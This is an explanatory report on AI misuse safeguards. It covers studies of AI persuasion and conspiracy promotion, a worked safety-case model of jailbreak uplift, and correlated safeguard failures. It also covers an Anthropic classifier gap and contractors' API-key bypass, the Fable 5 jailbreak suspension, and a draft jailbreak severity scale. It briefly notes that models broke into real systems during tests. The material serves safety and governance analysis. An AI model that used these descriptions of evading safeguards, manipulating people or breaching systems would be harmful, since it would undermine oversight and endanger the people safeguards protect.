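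Getting people to act is a somewhat different skill from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, talking to a model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Facts and evidence did most to change opinions but least to win signatures. The signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. AI also increased donations. When participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, it raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

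### Arguing people into and out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and later trials have supported this. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI could also increase such belief. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for or against it.

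Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points on a 0-to-100 scale when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly in statistical terms. GPT-4o with its ordinary safeguards produced similar results, so those safeguards did not stop it from promoting conspiracy theories.

Two findings were encouraging. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. In a later experiment with newer models, participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against a conspiracy greatly changed what people were willing to share, but arguments for it had little effect. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

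### From the laboratory to elections and fraud

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a model that was trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

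The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a barely detectable amount. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36. If opinions are treated as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign gained about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation gained 21.

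Most of the difference came from how people use chatbots. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did usually saw a passing mention, which persuaded them much less than a full discussion. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

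The number of votes a campaign changes is roughly *n* × *r* × *e*, where *n* is the number of people it contacts, *r* the share who have a real conversation and *e* the share of those who change their vote. Laboratory experiments measure *e*, but they pay participants, which keeps *r* close to 1. If a campaign contacts a million people and one in five would change their vote after a full conversation, it gains 200,000 votes if everyone talks to the model but 4,000 if only 2% do. Timing also matters because the effect can fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

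So the laboratory results probably overstate the danger to elections, as Linch also concludes. But the field experiment tested only one instruction on one low-profile issue, and a company could do more by training its model to persuade or by giving it biased sources. The experiment also did not test whether AI can get existing supporters to vote, which the petition results suggest may be easier than converting opponents.

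These experiments are less reassuring about fraud. A campaign needs to move many people, but a scammer can profit from the few who reply, and a victim who believes in a romance or an investment will keep talking without being paid. A low *r* therefore offers much less protection. On the other hand, giving a few pence of a research bonus to a famous charity is very different from sending savings to a stranger, so the donation result does not show how much AI would add to a scammer's takings. Criminals and governments are already trying to use AI this way. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremists using it to expand recruitment.

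### How companies classify the risk

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI explained that its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, and that it built safeguards to support this rule. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a research category. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

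OpenAI (2026) returned to persuasion in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to show how the company meets European and Californian law. The framework covers "harmful manipulation" and sets risk tiers for it. Its legal purpose suggests that regulators had more to do with the return than new evidence did. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the document defines systemic risk as a single incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. That definition is a poor fit for a campaign that slightly misleads millions of people. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework too, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes this to events in cybersecurity.

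Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by contrast added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the threshold as covering models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still lists manipulation as a form of misuse. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory and argues that as AI becomes part of everyday life, the company needs to know that people can't misuse it this way. Its tests measure both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries.

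Anthropic handles persuasion through its rules for customers. It once banned all campaign and lobbying content. In September 2025 it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters, because the broader rule had also blocked legitimate policy research and political writing.

A threshold based on ability alone works poorly for persuasion. Models already beat expert persuaders in the laboratory, yet the hidden campaign barely moved voters. Google's definition partly avoids this problem by requiring substantial effects in high-stakes situations, but a developer then has to predict how people will use the model. Rules for customers target the harm more directly, but they protect people only if the company can catch customers who break them.

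### What a safety argument could rest on

The strongest evidence is for requiring models to tell the truth. When Costello and colleagues instructed the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its persuasive effect when promoting conspiracies fell from about 12 points to 4.6, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the conspiracy at all, and often ended up arguing against it.

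A propagandist would leave that instruction out, so the developer has to train the habit into the model, which seems possible. GPT-5.2 complied with only 21% of requests to promote a conspiracy theory, and people who talked to it believed the theory less afterward. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88–97% of cases and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

Requiring a model to be accurate protects people less on topics other than conspiracy theories. The truthful version of GPT-4o still won some people over by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. Political questions usually have true arguments on both sides, so an honest model can still campaign for one side. In fraud, the important lie is often about who is writing, and a model cannot easily check whether its user has a flat to let.

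Disclosure helps if it gives people a reason for doubt. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that nearly 95% of participants believed the labels they saw, but that the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand instead warned participants that people can prompt models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. This cut the change in opinion by about half, without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Also telling people which side the model would take added no detectable benefit.

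A developer can show such a warning in its own app. It has much less control when a customer runs the model behind a fake profile on a dating site, where the warning would matter most.

Limits on mass accounts are meant to reduce *n*, the number of people a campaign can reach. They are a sensible idea with little direct evidence behind it. A single customer can reach thousands of people, as the company behind the fake dating apps did, so limiting the number of accounts is not enough. A limit on how many different people one customer's model may talk to would be more relevant, but it would also restrict every shop with a busy customer service bot. Slowing replies to human speed would remove much of the AI's advantage, but also much of what customers pay for.

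Detecting coordinated campaigns depends on the account-level monitoring described earlier, which has often caught operations only after they reached their audience. Detecting campaigns run by a chatbot's own developer requires outside observers. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so auditors could regularly send it the same questions and look for a political shift. That would work for a chatbot anyone can query, but it would not reveal a scam conducted in private messages, where the victim may be the only person outside the operation who sees the conversation.

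## Combining the safeguards into one estimate of risk

Every safeguard described so far can fail, so developers use several at once. Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how much risk remains with all of them in place. Results from testing each safeguard separately, such as the hours red-teamers spent looking for a jailbreak, don't measure the remaining risk.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose tests have shown that its model could help someone cause large-scale harm. Because the developer cannot argue that the model is incapable of this, it argues that the model, with its safeguards, adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also has developers switch from arguing that a model is incapable to arguing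 that its safeguards are sufficient once it has dangerous capabilities.

### Measuring the effort of evasion

The developer first picks one route to harm and one type of attacker. Clymer and colleagues choose novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need to make, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give). The developer plots how many requests each red-teamer has gotten fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards, then combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

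If the test is wrong, it should make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The developer therefore hires people who are better at evasion than a typical novice, pays them well for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. They can take the requests in any order and buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a criminal could.

Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. Red-teamers who would have been banned keep working, and the developer adds a penalty to their hours. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

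### From effort to expected harm

The developer then needs an uplift model, a calculation that converts hours of evasion into expected harm. It treats everything as a matter of time. A novice needs time to succeed, the AI saves some of it, and the safeguards use some of it up. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year *a*, the damage from a successful attempt *D*, the distribution *f*(*t*) of how long attackers persist, and the chance *p*(*t*) that someone who persists for time *t* succeeds. The annual risk is

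*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* three times: without the model, with the model unguarded, and with it guarded. For the guarded model, it takes the unguarded success curve and moves each point to a later time. If an attacker makes *Q* useful requests a day and needs *E*(*r*) extra days to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

*p*guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

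An attacker who obtains *r* answers is as likely to succeed as before, but gets them *E*(*r*) days later, and some attackers give up before then. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk without any model.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 100 novices a year attempt a type of cyberattack that does $10 million of damage if it succeeds, and the developer's limit is $2.5 million of added damage a year. Each month of useful work with the model takes another two months of evading safeguards, so someone who persists for six months gets as far as they would in two months with the unguarded model.

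| How long attackers persist | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with the unguarded model | Success with the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 70 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 6 months | 20 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

The unguarded model adds 3.3 successful attacks a year, or $33 million of damage. The guarded model adds 0.2, or $2 million, which is within the limit. The safeguards make the model useless to the least patient attackers and slow down the others.

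A universal jailbreak would change the result even if it took a long time to find. Suppose attackers spend two months finding one. Those who persist for a year then get ten months of unguarded use and a success rate of perhaps 10%. Expected successes rise to about 1.6, so the model adds $13 million of damage. The developer therefore needs to know whether attackers must work to get past the safeguards for each new request or only once.

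Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and concede that some of its assumptions are false. The result is also proportional to *a* and *D*, so if the experts underestimate the number of attempts tenfold, they underestimate the risk tenfold. The calculation is still useful for identifying which guesses matter. In the example, halving the number of three-month attackers would not change the guarded model's uplift, but halving the number of twelve-month attackers would cut it by a quarter.

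### Updating the estimate after release

Because someone may publish a jailbreak after release, the hypothetical developer keeps testing for as long as the model is available. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, then simulated a sudden failure to test whether it was short enough. In the simulation, novices start attempts at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless. With the example settings, the annual risk then took three months to pass the limit because the attackers still had a lot of work to do, so a developer that acted within a month would be in time. Anthropic met a similar deadline in June 2026, when it retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier within three weeks.

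A month would be far too long if an attacker could do the damage within days or needed only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases for future work. This is a large omission for cybersecurity, where a single working exploit may be enough to do the damage.

The finished safety case depends on four main claims:

1. The chosen route is the only one by which the model could add more than the permitted risk.
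2. The tests and the uplift model overestimate the risk if they are wrong.
3. The developer will correct a dangerous release within a month.
4. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as people can use the model.

The evidence for the first two is mostly expert judgement. For the fourth, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's own procedures and argue that it is unlikely any outsider could and would remove the safeguards. They do not discuss whether the developer might switch the safeguards off by accident.

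### When two layers fail together

The uplift model assumes that attempts are independent of each other. A developer that multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards also assumes that the safeguards fail independently.

Suppose a classifier fails to stop 10% of attackers and account monitoring also fails to stop 10%. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of attackers get past both. If the same people evade both, 10% do. In general, when the two safeguards have failure rates *q*₁ and *q*₂ and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the share of attackers who get past both is

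*q*₁*q*₂ + *ρ*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

Take the same 100 attackers and the same limit of $2.5 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that anyone who gets past both safeguards can use the model as if it were unguarded, and that everyone else gets no help:

| Correlation between failures | Attackers who get past both | Added successes a year | Added damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
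| 0 | 1% | 0.03 | $0.3 million |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.12 | $1.2 million |
| 1 | 10% | 0.33 | $3.3 million |

The risk in the last row is ten times that in the first and exceeds the limit, although neither safeguard has become worse on its own.

Some correlation between the safeguards' failures is likely. A skilled attacker will tend to be good at evading both, and splitting a project into harmless-looking requests across several accounts makes the project harder for either safeguard to recognise. A developer may also train both on the same examples, so that they miss the same things. The best remedy is to have the same red-teamers attack all the safeguards together and count how often they get through. Clymer and colleagues' main test does this for refusals and classifiers, but they test account bans separately, which could miss a trick that defeats both the bans and the classifiers.

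### Anthropic's argument about weapons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers its models as of 15 July and considers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought it odd that cyberattacks were not among the main threats.

Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups could already make known weapons and that AI would not help them much. The danger comes from less capable people, so the argument relies heavily on classifiers to keep them from getting the model's help. Mowshowitz objected that making a job much easier matters even for a group that could have done it anyway. Mowshowitz also concluded from the report that the AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources are. If so, a test without the institute's experts could make the classifiers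 look stronger than they are.

For new weapons, even a well-resourced group might need a model's help. Anthropic's evidence includes the models' performance on realistic biology tasks, trials that measure uplift, comparisons with experts and the impressions of specialists who used the models. Anthropic concludes that the models' poor strategic judgement makes a single conversation unlikely to help much, and that sustained use is the greater concern. Mowshowitz replied that a group might be missing only one piece of knowledge, which a single conversation could supply.

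Anthropic had also changed its threshold for new weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, but now covers only those that can replace scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give these groups significant uplift but judges that they cannot replace the experts. The old wording would have made it much harder to argue that the models were below the threshold.

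A catastrophe with a new weapon requires a group to try to make one, succeed, and then use it or let it escape. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gives each potential group a 1–10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5–20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold spread that would fit about ten such groups.

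Mowshowitz considers several of these estimates too low, especially the chance of accidental release. The probabilities of the steps may also rise together. If AI makes success more likely, more groups will think an attempt is worthwhile, so a developer that raises only its estimate of success will understate the effect of a more capable model.

Anthropic rated the risk as low for both known and new weapons, and stressed its substantial uncertainty about the new ones, according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull. This rating is hard to compare with a numerical limit like the one in Clymer and colleagues' method. Mowshowitz knew of no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium". Without one, an outsider can question the reasons for a rating but cannot easily show that the rating is wrong.

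### Eleven months without classifiers

The report also disclosed a serious gap in the safeguards. Anthropic introduced its blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reported that the gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

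Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers covered by its lower weapons threshold. It thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer.

The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off blocking and stopped the system from logging suspicious exchanges or sending them for review. So two layers failed together, and the logs and reviews could not reveal that blocking had failed.

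Some exemptions were deliberate, as Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan already allowed some users to have models without classifier restrictions on their answers. A company that needs such exemptions has to keep track of who has them, and in this case Anthropic lost track of an entire platform.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

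That is probably right, but the check could have missed a malicious transcript. About 378 of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming, which Anthropic thought an attacker could have used as cover. If one of those transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had only about an 8% chance of including it. Staff could have read all 378 without much trouble.

In a separate incident, a few contractors also got around the restrictions by exploiting a flaw to obtain an API key for models outside their assigned work. Anthropic confirmed this in April 2026 after an outside tip. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without its blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

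In February, Anthropic had rated the weapons risk as very low without considering the contractor platforms at all. It has now changed that past rating to low. It did so without having found any harm, because the discovery made it more likely that other gaps exist that nobody has noticed. This is a sensible reason to raise an estimate. (Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low, but mainly because of the incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests.)

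The contractor gap weakens any safety case that relies mainly on the strength of a classifier. In the example with two independent safeguards, attackers who get past both add about 0.03 successful attacks a year. If 2% of attackers find a route with no safeguards, they add 0.02 × 3.3, or about 0.07 attacks a year, which roughly triples the total. A perfect classifier would eliminate the original 0.03 but leave the 0.07. Further red-teaming wouldn't reveal the problem either, since red-teamers normally attack the product with its safeguards switched on.

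A developer therefore needs separate evidence of coverage. It could list every route to the model, including those for contractors, staff and business partners, and regularly test each one with harmless requests that the classifier should block. If a request got an answer or left no record, the developer would know within a day. This test could have caught the flag in May 2025.

### Outside checks by METR

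METR, an independent group that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed other parts of Anthropic's risk reports. Its reviews from May, October and November 2026 don't cover the weapons argument, but they are some evidence of how well Anthropic supports its ratings.

In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, but METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which anticipated the changes, still found the support inadequate.

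In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. The review was fairly brief and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

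The following month, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. Anthropic had estimated that the acceleration was below that threshold.

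METR had much more access for the November review. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it could not veto their published analysis. Anthropic could still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose which important evidence was missing.

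METR's agreement that the risk was low is somewhat reassuring, but a safety case should also let others check the reasoning. METR twice found the reasoning inadequate, and in November readers could not see most of the evidence that had persuaded METR the risk was low.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, can also request an outside review of the risk reports. It had not requested one for the August report by the time Anthropic published it. A review of the weapons argument would be particularly useful if the reviewers had METR's current access, because they could test whether the classifiers run on every route to the model.

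## The argument that the danger exists anyway

Clymer and colleagues' method subtracts the harm that attackers would do without any AI model. A developer can go further and also subtract the harm they could do with models that other companies already offer. What is left is the marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools already make possible. The argument for release then runs as follows:

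1. Other developers already offer the dangerous capability.
2. Attackers who can't use this model would use one of those, so withholding it prevents little harm.
3. Releasing it therefore adds little harm.

The second step is easy to overstate. Suppose that a fraction *r* of attackers would switch to a substitute, that the substitute provides a fraction *k* of the help the model would have provided, and that harm is proportional to help. Withholding the model then prevents a fraction 1 − *rk* of the harm it would have enabled. If 90% of attackers would switch to a substitute that is 80% as helpful, withholding the model still prevents 28% of the harm.

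Marginal risk became a prominent idea in the debate about open-weight models. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people who worry about such a model should assess the risk it adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. They found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. They were mainly asking for evidence, and that request applies equally to a developer who claims that the marginal risk is small.

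The argument is most convincing when a better substitute is free. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), an example policy on METR's website, exempts unreleased weights from certain protections if the model is less capable than every open-weight model on the market. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The argument had a public test in June 2026, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the Trump administration that its researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

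Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That afternoon the Commerce Department sent an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that night. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

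Anthropic responded that Fable added little risk beyond what already existed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the flaws as minor and already known, and says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also claims more broadly that Fable's safeguards reduced its risks to a level comparable with models already in use across the industry. Anthropic objected that if governments recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release anything.

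The administration disagreed about both the facts and the response. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that Amodei had refused and complained that the first call gave no details. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official accusing the company of "recklessness" and reports that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. The government also feared that the models could reach foreign military intelligence, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

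Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced with what other companies' models could produce. An administration official instead compared the underlying models, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If the bypass gave users all of that ability, the danger did not already exist elsewhere.

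Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and the review confirmed that weaker models could do the same. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

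This is good evidence that the material in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have produced, because testers can compare other models only with answers already obtained from Fable. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the administration does not appear to have published evidence to the contrary.

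Anthropic retrained its classifier to block the technique, even though this caused more false alarms. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the retraining prevented little harm because attackers could get the same help elsewhere, but it gave the government a specific change to test. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

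On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American companies and federal agencies, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick citing the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. That wording leaves open whether the government thought Anthropic had fixed a serious problem or now thought the problem was small.

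### OpenAI's twenty customers

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the administration, at the government's request. There were about 20 of these customers at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). An executive order from earlier that month had set up a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials were still working out the details.

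OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI accepted the restriction because of remaining uncertainty, especially about what people could do by combining Sol with other tools, but it did not want government approval to become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing who got access company by company, with no law or oversight.

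Restricting a model makes most sense when it is the first with a new ability and attackers have no substitute. It can be worthwhile even if other developers will catch up within months, because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws. People who argue from marginal risk can miss this benefit if they consider only whether attackers will get the ability eventually. Once several companies sell equally capable models, restricting one of them achieves much less.

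### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the June dispute on the lack of an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anthropic proposes five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score four things:

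- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

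The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Suppose a researcher spends months finding a jailbreak that makes a model write exploits for one common type of flaw in online shops. It works on many shops and usually at the first attempt, and no other available model can write these exploits. The researcher tells only the developer. Later someone publishes the technique, and later still another company releases a free model that writes the same exploits without a jailbreak:

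| | Reported privately | Published | Free model available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | Zero |
| Breadth | Medium | Medium | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | High | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Zero | Maximum | Not scored |
| Result | Sum of the scores | Higher sum | CJS-0 |

The last column shows that the scale measures marginal risk. The shops are in more danger than before, but the jailbreak no longer adds to that danger. A developer could reasonably give the jailbreak a low priority, since fixing it would not protect the shops, but CJS-0 does not mean that the exploits are harmless.

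By Anthropic's account, the capability gain from the Fable bypass was zero or close to it, while the administration considered it high. The scale would have shown that the two sides disagreed mainly about this one score, but someone would still have had to find out what the bypass could do.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The newsletter supports a common scale but warns that severity scores don't account for where a model is used. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter also expresses doubt that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates.

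CNAS proposes that the US government rate each jailbreak by its universality, its depth, the danger of what it unlocks, and how widely it can spread. Depth means whether the jailbreak works only for a single answer or throughout a long task in which the model acts as an agent. Government testers would also try the jailbreak on other developers' models.

Anthropic still described its scale as an early draft in late November 2026, and does not appear to have published a final version.

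### When competitors carry on

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a related argument about a collective action problem. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic adopted this reasoning in version 3.0, in February 2026, and said that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

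The argument needs two further premises. Competitors must be likely to continue regardless of what the careful company does, and the company's presence at the frontier must do more good than its models do harm. Outsiders can hardly test the second premise, and any developer would like to believe it about itself.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe how the exceptions grew. The first version allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second allowed them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible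 Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the old policy was more binding than it was.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also point out that a company that believes it can't solve the problem alone should push harder for regulation.

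The policy places extra requirements on Anthropic when it relies on marginal risk. If the company judges that the industry's total risk is high and justifies its decision partly by comparison with competitors, its risk report must describe those competitors' abilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also explain the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report.

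Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker. It makes no such promise when some competitors are careful and others are not, which seems the most likely case.

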